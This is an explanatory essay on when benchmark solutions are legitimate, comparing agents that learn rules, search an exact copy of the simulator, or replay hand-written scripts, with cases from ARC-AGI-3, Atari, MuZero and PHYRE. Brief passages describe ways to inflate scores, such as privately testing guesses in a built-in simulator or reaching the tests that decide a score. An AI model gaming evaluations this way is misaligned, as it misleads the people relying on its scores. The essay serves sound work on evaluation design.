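# Where to draw the line on legitimate benchmark solutions: planning with the real simulator and hand-coded rules

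## Two disputed ways to score well: searching the real simulator and writing rules for the test

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks may be board games, video games, driving routes or errands for a robot. Researchers in artificial intelligence use benchmarks to compare systems and track progress. People usually take a high score as evidence of an ability. For example, if a program finishes many unfamiliar games, it is presumably good at working them out.

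Two practices make that reading unreliable. In one, the system has access to the program that runs the test, or an exact copy of it, and tries out moves there before making any that count. In the other, a person who has studied the test writes some or all of the answers into the system. Both practices raise scores, but both also have legitimate uses, so banning either outright would exclude good work.

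### Agents, environments and models

An agent is whatever chooses the actions, and its environment is everything it interacts with. If a robot vacuum cleaner is the agent, the environment is the flat, including the furniture and the cat. The agent acts, the environment changes, and the agent gets an observation of the result.

The environment in a benchmark is usually a program that computes what happens during the test. The ground-truth simulator is that program or an exact copy of it. For example, a player who owns the same arcade machine used at a tournament has a ground-truth simulator at home, and can lose on it many times without affecting the tournament result.

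A learned model is a predictor of what actions do, which the agent builds from what it has observed. For example, after a few stops in a hired car, a driver can predict how much the car will brake for a given push on the pedal. The prediction may be wrong, and the driver finds that out by braking.

Textbooks do not always separate models from simulators. Platt's lecture slides, *Planning and Learning*, define a model as anything the agent can use to predict how the environment will respond, including a simulator. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a model as representing the agent's understanding of its environment. A copied game program clearly fits Platt's definition, but it fits the textbook's only if that definition is stretched. Much of the disagreement about simulators stems from this difference.

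Planning means comparing possible action sequences by predicting their results before acting. Tree search does this systematically. It starts from the present position and considers each possible move, then each move that could follow, and so on. A chess player who thinks "if I take the pawn, she takes my bishop" is searching a small tree. Planning therefore needs a source of predictions. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error, points out that classical search and planning algorithms need a predefined model of how one state leads to the next.

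### A key, a door and three agents

In an invented puzzle, a wall splits a 10-by-10 grid, and the only way through is a locked door. A key lies on the agent's side of the wall and an exit on the other side. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Stepping onto the key picks it up, walking into the door with the key opens it, and walking into anything solid does nothing. The shortest solution takes 12 moves: five to the key, three more to the door, and four from there to the exit.

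The state of the puzzle depends on which of the 100 cells the agent occupies, whether it holds the key, and whether the door is open. That gives 100 × 2 × 2 = 400 states, a slight overcount because the agent can't stand inside a wall. The agent sees only coloured squares. Nobody tells it what the yellow square is for, or that reaching the green one ends the game.

Three agents take the test.

The explorer presses buttons to see what they do. After a few moves it has a rule for each button, and after bumping into walls a few times it has a rule for those too. It steps on the yellow square, which disappears. It then tries the brown square that blocked it earlier, and this time it walks through. It builds a learned model from these observations, plans inside that model, and reaches the exit. Suppose this takes 60 moves, most of them used to find out how the game works.

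*Twin* (2026) describes one working system of this kind. The agent writes its own simulator of an unknown game as a computer program, and plans in it only after rewriting it to reproduce every move observed so far. It cleared 179 of 183 levels across 25 games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games without instructions, while the same underlying model playing directly cleared one game. Working out what counts as winning was harder than working out how the game behaves, because every move gives evidence about the game's behavior but only a completed level shows what a win looks like.

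The copier gets the game's program before its first move and runs a breadth-first search on the copy. The search looks at every position one move away, then every position two moves away, and so on, skipping any it has already seen. There are 4¹², or 16,777,216, sequences of 12 moves, but most only lead back to positions already seen. The search tries four moves from each of at most 400 states, so it needs at most 1,600 simulator calls, meaning queries to the program that do not count as actions in the scored run. A laptop finishes this in well under a second. The copier then plays the 12 moves it found. It never has to find out what a key does, because the copied program computes that.

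Researchers sometimes build such an agent on purpose. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) includes one to put the other scores in context. It has the ground-truth simulator for every environment and plans by breadth-first search. Its score on the prediction tasks is an upper bound for any method that predicts the next state, but its score on the planning tasks is only a reference point, because another planner might do better.

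The script-follower repeats 12 button presses that someone wrote down when they played the puzzle the day before. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, openly released a real program of this kind, which scores 100% on the benchmark's public games by replaying human play, to show how little a public score proves. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, describes the same thing happening with human intelligence tests. Developers who could see the test items solved the abstract form of the problems themselves and coded the solution into a program. In Chollet's view, the developers took the test, not the AI.

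### What the finish rate leaves out

All three agents finish the puzzle, so each has a finish rate of 100%. Running it a thousand more times would not distinguish them, because the finish rate only measures whether an agent finishes, and these agents differ in how they reach the end.

A move count measures learning only when every agent is new to the game and has nowhere else to try things out. Under those conditions it can help, because, as ARC Prize notes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a score based on completion alone does not show how efficiently a system learned. But here the explorer took 60 moves and the others took 12 each, so counting moves puts the only agent that learned anything in last place. The count leaves out the copier's 1,600 simulator calls and the practice that the script's author did the day before.

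In serious research too, programs with different access to the rules can score equally well. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built a program that learned its own model and matched the playing strength of an earlier one that was given the rules of the games. Playing strength alone would not have shown which program had been given the rules.

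Changing the test shows how the agents differ. The outcomes below follow from how each agent works and assume that the explorer learns each rule, though it could fail to.

| Change to the test | Explorer | Copier | Script-follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key lies in a different cell | Finishes, probably faster than before, since it has the rules already | Finishes, by searching the updated program | Arrives at the locked door without the key and fails |
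| The door now needs two keys | Makes a wrong prediction, explores again, finishes late | Finishes if it can copy the new program, fails if it has only the old one | Fails |
| No program exists to copy, because the puzzle is a real room | Finishes, slowly | Has nothing to search and cannot plan | Finishes, provided nothing in the room has moved |

Moving the key exposes a script written for its original position, but doesn't affect an agent that plans by searching copies of the simulator. Taking away access to the simulator exposes that agent, but the script still works. An organiser worried about both practices therefore needs more than one check.

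Organisers usually check against scripts with a held-out set, which consists of test items they keep from developers so that nobody can build a system around them. How much a held-out set proves depends on how new its items are. *Continual-ARC* (2026), a benchmark of learning over a long series of tasks, separates new instances from new rules. Changing the random seed (the number from which a generator produces its puzzles) changes only the instances, which in the grid puzzle would mean moving the key. The benchmark's private set holds 98 rules that developers have not seen, which is closer to the door that needs two keys. The organisers run the submitted code themselves, so the tasks never reach a submitter's machine. These measures do not stop a copier that can read the game program during the test.

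### Why neither practice is always improper

Chess programs search with the exact rules of chess, and hardly anyone objects, because the rules are public, both sides have them, and the contest is about choosing good moves. Likewise, a warehouse operator with an accurate floor plan has no good reason to make a robot learn where the walls are.

Hand-written knowledge is hard to rule out because the explorer has some too. Suppose it presses "right" in three different cells, moves one cell to the right each time, and concludes that the button works that way everywhere. The same observations fit a game in which the button works only in those three cells. Since the data fit both readings, the explorer must be relying on an inductive bias, which is any built-in assumption that makes an agent favour some solutions over others. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) traces this argument to a 1980 paper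 by Mitchell, who held that observations alone are never enough to pick out one generalization.

Anyone who draws a straight line through a few points on a chart is assuming that the relationship is linear, which can be a bad assumption. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) explains that if the true relationship is a curve such as y = x², a straight-line model stays inaccurate however much data it gets. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, observes that experts typically supply such assumptions by hand.

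All three agents contain knowledge that a person supplied. The assumption that a button does the same thing everywhere would help in thousands of games, the rule "pick up small bright objects before trying doors" would help in fewer, and the list of 12 button presses helps in only one. There is no obvious point at which general knowledge turns into an answer key, so benchmark designers who want a limit have to choose one.

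With agents built on language models, the hand-written part is often in the harness, the software that gives the model prompts, memory, tools and a way to act. The AI company Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that a test of "an agent" is a test of the harness and the model working together. The harness can change the score a great deal even when it contains no answers. ARC Prize measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with a harness that carried forward only the model's own notes, and at 98.6%, at the same reasoning setting, with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. A harness could also contain a copied simulator or a script, and a reader who sees only the model's name beside the score would not know.

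Which of the three agents solved the intended problem depends on the ability or task that the benchmark's designers say the score measures. Chollet accepts performance on a task as the right measure if, and only if, handling that task as specified is the whole goal. If the designers wanted a route through this particular grid, all three agents produced one, and the script used the least computation at test time. If they wanted to use the same grid, key and door to find out whether an agent can work out unfamiliar rules, only the explorer gave them any evidence.

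The designers have the best claim to decide, since they know why they built the puzzle. But entrants can only follow rules they have read. If the designers announce their purpose after the copier has reached the top of the ranking, its developer can fairly object that it broke no published rule.

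## Say what the score is meant to show

The copier's developer would have had little to complain about if the designers had announced, before anyone entered, what they would conclude from a high score. Designers need to do this before they set rules about simulators or hand-written code, because the same shortcut can invalidate one conclusion without affecting another. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), a critique of how researchers evaluate AI agents, makes a similar point about overfitting, which happens when an agent fits the test items too closely to work on others. It says that which kinds of overfitting matter depends on the agent's purpose and on how general the benchmark's creator wants it to be. The paper makes benchmark creators responsible for preventing shortcuts, since that is much easier than inspecting every agent.

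### Three claims that a score can support

The most modest claim is the task claim, that a machine can now do this task. For the grid puzzle, this means that a program can get from the start to the exit, and one honest run establishes it. Neither simulator search nor hand-coded rules undermine this claim. The copier supports it best, because its breadth-first search shows that a 12-move solution exists and that no shorter one does. The explorer's 60 moves can't show that, and the script-follower shows only that its own 12 moves work. The claim covers only the conditions that come with the task, so a search through a grid program establishes nothing about a real room.

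The method claim is that a particular method learns tasks of this kind, for example that an agent starting without the rules can learn key-and-door puzzles from its own moves. For this claim, it matters how the agent got its solution. The explorer's score is evidence for the claim. The script-follower's score isn't, because the person who wrote the script did the learning, and neither is the copier's, because the copier had the rules from the start. But the copier's score is good evidence for a claim about a different method, that breadth-first search solves such puzzles when it has an exact simulator.

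Hand-coded parts don't weaken a method claim if they do something the claim doesn't cover. For example, a claim about learning what coloured squares do isn't weakened by a hand-written routine that reads the squares off the screen. Developers can check whether learning contributed to a score with an ablation, which means removing one component and running the test again. If the explorer still finishes with its learning switched off, its score isn't evidence of learning. BASALT, a Minecraft competition for methods that learn from human feedback, is built around a method claim.

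The broadest claim is that the system can handle tasks its makers did not foresee. ARC Prize includes this ability in its definition of artificial general intelligence, and *ARC-AGI-3* is meant to test it by scoring agents on their first contact with unfamiliar games. A score earned by following rules written for a particular task can't support this claim, because whoever wrote the rules must have foreseen the task.

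The copier is harder to judge. It handles puzzles that its makers did not foresee, such as the door that needs two keys, as long as each one comes with its own simulator. How useful that is depends on where people want to use the system, since household chores and most office work don't come with a program that computes their true consequences. The explorer supports the claim without needing a simulator, but a single puzzle is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

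Broad claims need equally broad tests, which agent benchmarks often lack. *AI Agents That Matter* sorted 17 agent benchmarks into four levels of generality, and the level determines what a benchmark should hide from developers. Most of the 17 had no appropriate held-out set. Seven had no held-out set and no sign of plans to add one.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1950s under the name construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety or intelligence, that people infer from behaviour because they can't observe it directly. Cronbach and Meehl developed the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), after an American Psychological Association committee had tried to specify what research a test needs before publication.

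In one of their examples, a test's scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. A researcher who reports this correlation has no interpretation to defend until they say that the test measures proneness to anxiety. It might instead measure academic ambition, in which case a threat to the students' finances should give different results, so the researcher has to check.

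A finish rate, like a correlation, doesn't show what caused it. An accurate count is enough to show that an agent finished every puzzle, but the claim that it can work out unfamiliar games requires an argument that rules out other explanations, such as the agent's use of a copied game program or a script.

Cronbach and Meehl also allow for tests that need no such argument. If the test samples the work that matters, the tested behaviour "may be an end in itself". The task claim relies on this kind of test. Construct validity becomes relevant when nobody has an adequate direct measure of the quality they care about, which is usually the case for a method claim or an unforeseen-task claim.

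Forty years later Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores and not to the test itself. On that view the grid puzzle is valid for some claims and invalid for others. Messick also named "construct-irrelevant easiness", where a person scores well for reasons unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. Both disputed practices can cause it. One example is a musician in a sight-reading test who has already practiced the piece. The script-follower is a close match. The copier matches too if the puzzle is meant to test working out unfamiliar rules, but not if it is meant to test choosing good moves under known ones.

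Messick warned that deciding what counts as irrelevant is "tricky and contentious". Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might distort a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Analyzing the agent can't settle that kind of question, so someone has to say which construct the benchmark is meant to test.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) uses construct validity to criticise AI benchmarks of supposedly general ability. In the paper's history, shared benchmarks took hold in the 1980s for narrow practical jobs such as speech recognition, where researchers could check whether the test resembled the job. Later datasets were meant to measure much broader abilities. GLUE, a set of English-language tasks, was supposed to evaluate general language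 understanding. Its creators picked the tasks from 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues, and filtered them mainly on practical grounds such as licensing. A model that does well on GLUE can do those tasks, but Raji and colleagues deny that this amounts to understanding language in general.

They recommend that benchmarks stick to concrete, well-scoped tasks, and that researchers study broader abilities by other means, including ablations. Taken literally, this advice would rule out any benchmark for the claim that a system can handle unforeseen tasks. That seems too strict for tests built from new games that developers have never seen. Such tests address part of the complaint, but not all of it, because the games still come from one group of designers with one idea of what a game is.

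*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often the designers of language-model benchmarks argue that their benchmarks are valid. A keyword search and a language model narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. Of these, 78.2% defined the ability they were testing, though 47.8% of the definitions were for abilities with several competing definitions or no clear one. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it should, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

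The percentages are rough, because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately and the sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Still, nearly half of these papers lack the argument needed to judge whether a disputed solution is legitimate.

Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems for testing mathematical reasoning. Solving them also takes arithmetic, so its creators gave their own model a calculator. That seems fair, because they weren't trying to measure arithmetic. Bean and colleagues would still rather build the help into the benchmark, by letting a model answer with an expression that the scoring program then evaluates, so that scores don't vary with each team's setup. When the construct is choosing moves, a simulator can serve the same purpose as the calculator, and there too it would be better for every entrant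 to get the same one.

A designer who calls a benchmark "planning" or "exploration" needs more evidence than the name that it measures that ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. If reasoning benchmarks measure reasoning, their rankings should resemble one another more than they resemble those of knowledge benchmarks, but often they didn't. The accuracy score of BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. However, a model that reasons well may also know a lot, so reasoning and knowledge benchmarks could produce similar rankings even if both were sound. The study also covered only single exchanges, not agents acting over many steps.

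### Chollet's formula

Construct validity gives an organiser a reason to object to the copier or the script-follower, but no way to decide how much either practice should count against a score. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the 2019 paper that introduced the first ARC benchmark, offers one. It separates skill, which is how well a system does a task, from skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how little the system needs to get good at a new task, and it defines intelligence as that efficiency. Skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence because, as ARC Prize puts it, developers can "buy" skill with unlimited training data or unlimited priors (what the system knows before it sees the task).

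Chollet also sets a stricter standard than ordinary generalisation, which only requires a system to handle situations it has not encountered before. Developer-aware generalisation requires that the situations also be new to the system's developer. The script-follower meets the ordinary standard on its first run because the puzzle is new to the program, but it fails the stricter one because its author played the puzzle the day before.

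The formula, with subscripts left out, is:

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ ( p × GD / (P + E) ) ]

- I is the system's intelligence over a chosen set of tasks.
- ω is the value that people place on being good at the task, which is a matter of judgement.
- θ is the level of skill that counts as good enough.
- Σ is a sum over curricula. A curriculum is one possible course of practice that brings the system up to level θ, and p is its probability.
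- GD is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that the practice does not give away. It is 0 if a perfect solution to the practice material already solves the test.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts.
- E stands for experience, the share that the system picks up from practice. Only new and relevant information counts.

Chollet measures these shares by algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Suppose the shortest solution to a puzzle is 200 bits long when written from scratch, but 150 bits when it can use the agent's starting code. The starting code then supplies 50 of the 200 bits, and P is 0.25.

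Hand-coded rules count toward P. A general assumption about buttons raises P slightly, and a list of the right 12 presses raises it almost to 1. Simulator calls count toward E, because the agent learns from a call what an action would do, just as it would from a practice move. E grows with the information the calls return, so a thousand calls that reveal nothing new do not raise it. One could argue that a game program installed in the agent beforehand belongs under P instead, but the total would be the same because the formula adds P and E.

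In this worked example, the three agents practise on the original puzzle and then take the scored test on the version with two keys. We assume that the copier has the new program and that the script's author has already played the new version, so all three have a perfect finish rate. There is a single curriculum, and ω, θ and p are all 1. GD is 0.5, meaning that the original puzzle gives away half of the solution. The values of P and E are invented.

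| Agent | P | E | P + E | I = 0.5 / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.25 |
| Copier | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Script-follower | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

All three finish at the same rate, but the explorer's value is two and a half times that of the other two. The formula lowers the copier's value for its experience and the script-follower's for its priors, and the two end up equal. Neither is disqualified for its disputed practice, and an organiser can ask every entrant to declare the experience and priors it used.

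On a strict reading, the copier's GD should be close to 0, not 0.5, because its calls to the two-key program amount to practice on the scored puzzle. Its value of I is then close to 0 too. By the same reasoning, if the organiser uses one identical puzzle for practice and scoring, GD is 0 for everybody, including the explorer, and the result shows nothing about intelligence in Chollet's sense.

### Objections

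Nobody can calculate P, because no general procedure finds the length of the shortest program. That length also depends on the programming language, and for a puzzle this small, the choice of language could outweigh the differences between agents. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, also doubts that intelligence reduces entirely to skill-acquisition efficiency, though it accepts such efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence.

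Language models make the measurement even harder, because outsiders rarely know what is in the training data. ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier ARC benchmark, whose puzzles encode colours as numbers. The prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colour code, yet the model's reasoning matched numbers to the right colours. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show how many points that training added to the score.

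An organiser can account for priors fairly well without measuring them exactly. One option is to design tasks where extra knowledge doesn't help. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to use games that call only for basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide, and it leaves out words, numbers and cultural symbols. Rough comparisons are often enough too, since a list of button presses is easy to tell from a general assumption without a calculation. The formula would not work as a precise ranking score, but it is still useful as a checklist of what to ask entrants.

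A second complaint, that users only care whether the job gets done, is right for some users. Someone who will run a system on exactly the tested task, with the simulator available, needs only the task claim and should be happy with the copier. But most buyers want the system for jobs that no benchmark included. Cronbach and Meehl made this point about psychological testing, where a counsellor has to predict behaviour in new situations and therefore needs to know what general attribute the test measures. So even someone with no interest in intelligence has a practical reason to ask which claim the score supports.

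The objection that designers can redefine the intended problem after models do well on it is harder to dismiss. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes the series as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and human-level general intelligence, and calls that gap "definitionally a moving target" which requires new versions. It also suggests, after models had done well on the first two versions, that developers may have trained on enormous numbers of similar tasks, deliberately or not, and so reduced the need to adapt during the test. That may well be true, but a designer who just disliked the result could make the same argument.

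Some redefinition is healthy, though. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature. People first judged heat by touch, and they came to trust the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch. They then found it so much more regular that they made it the standard and treated touch as fallible. Designers likewise learn what their benchmark measures partly by watching how systems beat it, and they should be free to use what they learn.

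They can fairly apply the new definition to the next version and let the old score stand for the claim they published with it. If they think the old score misleads people, they can build a new test that the same system fails and publish that result next to the old one.

For the grid puzzle, the published claim could be two sentences: "A high score shows that an agent can work out the rules of an unfamiliar grid game from its own scored moves. It does not show that the agent finds the shortest route." The copier's developer can see from the first sentence, before entering, that a search of the game's program won't count as evidence. With the second sentence published, the designers can't later mark the explorer down for taking 60 moves.

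## Decide whether the agent may plan with the real simulator

Once the designers have published what a high score shows, they can decide whether entrants may query the test's simulator between scored moves. The copier in the grid puzzle depended entirely on such queries. How much these queries help depends on what the agent would otherwise have to predict.

### What an exact simulator gives the agent

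The copier needs at most 1,600 simulator calls because it skips positions it has already seen. An agent with a learned model can skip them too, but it can't rely on all 1,600 predictions being correct. Because the real simulator's results are correct, the copier works out all 12 moves in advance and could play them without seeing the screen.

Suppose a learned model predicts a single step correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent. It predicts every step of a 12-step plan correctly with probability 0.98¹², or about 78%, and every step of a 60-step plan with probability of about 30%. To get 99% of 12-step plans right, it would have to predict about 99.92% of single steps correctly.

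This calculation is too favorable to the learned model in one respect. A planner looks for the best predicted result, which may be best only because the prediction is wrong. A complete model of the puzzle contains 1,600 predictions, one for each move from each state, and at 98% accuracy 32 of them are wrong. If one of those 32 predicts a gap in the wall that doesn't exist, breadth-first search may well choose a route through it, because the gap shortens the route.

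In another respect the calculation is too pessimistic, because the agent can play one move, look at the screen and plan again instead of committing to all 12 moves at the start. Nagabandi and colleagues, in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017), planned this way for simulated robots and noted that replanning compensates well for model errors. In the grid puzzle, walking into a wall wastes one move, but replanning helps much less when a wrong move can't be undone.

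Besides the next position, an exact simulator can also give the agent the legal moves, whether the game is over and how many points each move earns. A rule about access should list these separately, because researchers often allow some and not others. Nagabandi and colleagues' planner learned how actions change the robot's state, but it used the true reward function to rate its plans. Providing that function is reasonable when the user sets the goal anyway. In a game without instructions, it could solve the harder part of the problem for the agent, since *Twin*'s agent had more trouble working out what counts as winning than how the games behave.

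Entrants may also ask whether they can read the simulator's code or only query it. The difference can be small. In automated planning, programs usually read a formal description of every action, with its preconditions and effects. In *Purely Declarative Action Representations are Overrated*, Francès, Ramírez and colleagues built a planner that works without these descriptions. It is given the structure of states and goals, and it calls a simulator to find out what an action does. It solved 282 of 380 standard problems, while the best planner with access to the full descriptions solved 283. Results varied widely by type of problem. The simulator-based planner solved 19 of 20 problems of one type, against 5 for the other planner, but only 9 of 20 of another type, where the other planner solved them all. Still, an organiser who forbids reading the game's code but allows unlimited queries is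 probably not restricting entrants much.

### Atari: one emulator, two kinds of result

Much of the early experience comes from games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s and 80s. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2013) turned hundreds of them into a test platform for general agents. The platform runs the games on an emulator, a program that reproduces the console. An agent can save the emulator's state and return to it later, so it can try a move, see what follows and take it back.

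Bellemare and colleagues allowed planning with the real simulator and reported its results separately from those for learning. Search gave the best score on 49 of 55 games, but it took about 15 seconds to choose each action in games that run at 60 frames a second.

These games are hard even with an exact simulator. The joystick allows 18 actions, so four decisions in a row give 104,976 possible sequences, and a five-minute game has 18,000 frames. *Classical Planning with Simulators* (Lipovetzky, Ramirez and Geffner, 2015) notes that plain breadth-first search looked only about 0.3 seconds ahead.

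One search discards most of the states it generates. The console's memory holds 128 bytes, each with 256 possible values, and the search keeps a new state only if some byte has a value that hasn't yet appeared in that byte during the search. This limits it to 589,824 generated states in the worst case, and it typically looked between 6 and 22 seconds ahead. The standard method at the time was UCT, which simulates many continuations and favors moves that have scored well so far. With both methods capped at 150,000 new simulated frames per decision, this search outscored UCT in 31 of 54 games and lost to it in 19.

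In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a ten-lane road, UCT scored nothing. The chicken must move up at least 240 times before it earns a point, and random play almost never does that. The novelty search had the best score of all the methods on this game. Both programs used the same emulator, so a better model of the game can't explain the difference. (The two also differed in how often they could change their move, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

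Lipovetzky and colleagues warn that planning and learning scores on Atari aren't directly comparable, because a learning agent has to produce a controller that acts without looking ahead. They then report that their search beat the best learning agent on all seven games for which they had that agent's scores. Readers will compare the two kinds of score even when researchers don't, which is one reason to print the type of simulator access next to every score.

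The search budget belongs there too. *Deep Policies for Width-Based Planning in Pixel Domains* (2019) lists scores for the same novelty search at 0.5 and 32 seconds per decision. The extra time raised the score from 1,350 to 262,500 on *Asterix* and from 1,316 to 14,010 on *Alien*, but on *Boxing* the score fell from 99.4 to 79.0. Someone who sees only the larger *Asterix* score might credit the algorithm with a gain that came mostly from longer search.

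Critics of emulator search also object that the console's memory contains facts a player can't see on the screen. Bandres, Bonet and Geffner (2018), in *Planning with Pixels in (Almost) Real Time*, addressed this by measuring novelty from the screen, so that the results could be compared with those of humans and learning agents. According to *Planning for Novelty* (2021), their planner with half a second per decision had the best score in 30.6% of games, compared with 32.6% for a human expert and 24.4% for deep reinforcement learning. This comparison is fairer than earlier ones, but the planner, unlike the human, could still take moves back.

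In *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play Using Offline Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2014), Guo, Singh and colleagues avoided this problem by using the slow search to generate training data. They ran UCT on seven games, usually with 10,000 simulated continuations per decision, and recorded 800 complete playthroughs of each game. This took a few days per game. They then trained a neural network to predict the search's chosen action from the last four screen images. The trained network chooses an action in about a ten-thousandth of a second, without using the emulator to plan.

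| Game | DQN, the best earlier real-time learner | Network trained on search | The search itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 5,388 | 7,233 |
| Breakout | 168 | 215 | 406 |
| Enduro | 470 | 601 | 788 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Q*bert | 1,952 | 13,189 | 18,850 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 2,701 | 3,257 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 670 | 2,354 |

The network beat DQN on every game except *Pong*, where both were close to the maximum of 21. It also inherited the search's limitations. In *Seaquest*, a submarine earns a large reward for bringing six divers to the surface, but this takes longer than the search looked ahead, so the search didn't plan rescues and the network didn't learn to make them.

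A rule worded only as "no access to the simulator" would disqualify this network and nearly every agent that learns by playing, since they all train on the emulator. An organiser who wants to ban access only at test time needs to specify that in the rule.

The General Video Game AI competition, in which programs play games that their authors haven't seen, makes this distinction in its entry rules. Entrants in the planning tracks can query a forward model, which takes an action and returns the next state of the game, but entrants in the learning track can't. Francès and colleagues mention the competition's games and Atari as simulators that a planner can search directly.

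### AlphaZero had the rules and MuZero learned them

In board games, everyone has an exact simulator. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero, a program that learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. They disclose that its search used perfect knowledge of the rules to compute the position after each move, tell when a game had ended and score it.

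AlphaZero's access to the rules of chess can't explain why it beat Stockfish, because Stockfish had them too. In 100 games AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It also used its simulator far less, examining about 80,000 positions a second compared with about 70 million for Stockfish. The programs ran on different hardware, so the margin is hard to interpret.

Comparing AlphaZero with MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues built two years later, shows how much those rules helped. AlphaZero's search used them to find the next position, list the legal moves and stop when the game was over. MuZero's search uses a learned model for all three. It may consider illegal moves or continue past checkmate, but the network soon learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games.

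MuZero still gets the legal moves in the current position from the real environment. Most people would call this harmless because MuZero doesn't use the environment to look further ahead. A ban on "any use of the rules" would exclude MuZero, but a ban on simulator calls during search would allow it.

In Go, MuZero's learned model worked as well for search as the real rules that AlphaZero used. MuZero kept up with AlphaZero even when Schrittwieser and colleagues gave both trained programs up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as their searches in training. In Atari, extra search helped MuZero only slightly, and stopped helping at around 100 simulations per move. The researchers suspect that its model of the Atari games was less accurate.

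MuZero learned its model from experience, and its main Atari result took 20 billion frames, more than ten years of play at the console's normal speed. In Chollet's terms, it had fewer priors and much more experience. The result is strong evidence that an agent can learn a model good enough to plan in, but it provides no evidence that the agent can do so in its first few minutes with a new game.

### PHYRE charges for every look

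*PHYRE* (Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) is a set of physics puzzles that lets agents use the simulator but penalises them for it. The puzzles are set in a two-dimensional world of balls and bars with gravity and a little friction. In the easier tier, the agent places one ball and lets the simulation run. It succeeds if, for example, the green ball ends up touching the blue wall. If it fails, the scene resets and the agent tries again.

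During training, agents can use the simulator as much as they like. In the test, every valid run counts as an attempt, with a limit of 100 per puzzle. The score, AUCCESS, is a weighted average:

AUCCESS = Σ (wₖ × sₖ) / Σ wₖ, where wₖ = log(k + 1) − log(k)

Here k runs from 1 to 100, and sₖ is the percentage of puzzles that the agent solves within k attempts. The weights shrink quickly, so early attempts matter most. An agent scores 100 if it solves every puzzle on its first attempt, 85 if it always needs two attempts, and 48 if it always needs eleven. The best original baseline agent scored 56.2 on one-ball puzzles of a kind it hadn't trained on, and random guessing scored 13.0.

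The scheme only works if every guess an agent tests counts as an attempt. The designers chose the one-ball puzzles so that random guessing takes no more than 10,000 attempts on average. An agent with the real simulator built in could test those guesses privately, submit the one that worked and score close to 100 without knowing anything about physics.

Bakhtin and colleagues discouraged entrants from calling the real simulator inside the agent or writing PHYRE's physics in by hand, which they described as "violating the spirit of the benchmark". They encouraged entrants to learn a forward model that imitates the simulator, and *Forward Prediction for Physical Reasoning* (2020) later tested such models.

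On the most natural reading, they cared about where the agent's model came from, not how accurate it was. That seems right. If an agent learned PHYRE's physics so well from the training puzzles that it could solve new ones by trial and error in its own model, it would have done what the benchmark asks for. An organiser who bans "exact simulation" without mentioning the model's origin would disqualify that agent too.

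The wording is weak because "discourage" and "spirit" leave a determined entrant room to argue. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023), a review, gives 86% as the highest AUCCESS it found. That number is informative only if readers can assume that no simulator was running inside the agent.

### Websites and code repositories

Agents built on language models raise the same question, with more at stake than a lost game. Some of them search by acting. *TreeFlex* (2026), whose own agents navigate a tree of attempts, mentions Koh and colleagues' work on web agents and describes SWE-Search, which uses tree search to look for software fixes. SWE-Search stores each version of the code in a structure like that of git, a version-control tool, so it can return exactly to any earlier version.

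Planning with the real simulator is fair for software tasks, because a programmer doing the same job would also have version control and would try a change, run the tests and undo it. The simulator is nearly the same as the real work environment, at least until the code runs on a live server or the agent gets access to the tests that decide its score.

Websites are harder to rewind. In *Clearing the Fog* (2026), agents in an online shop backtrack by pressing the Back button. In databases and a text-based science simulation, no single action restores an earlier state, so the agents backtrack only in their own record of what they have tried.

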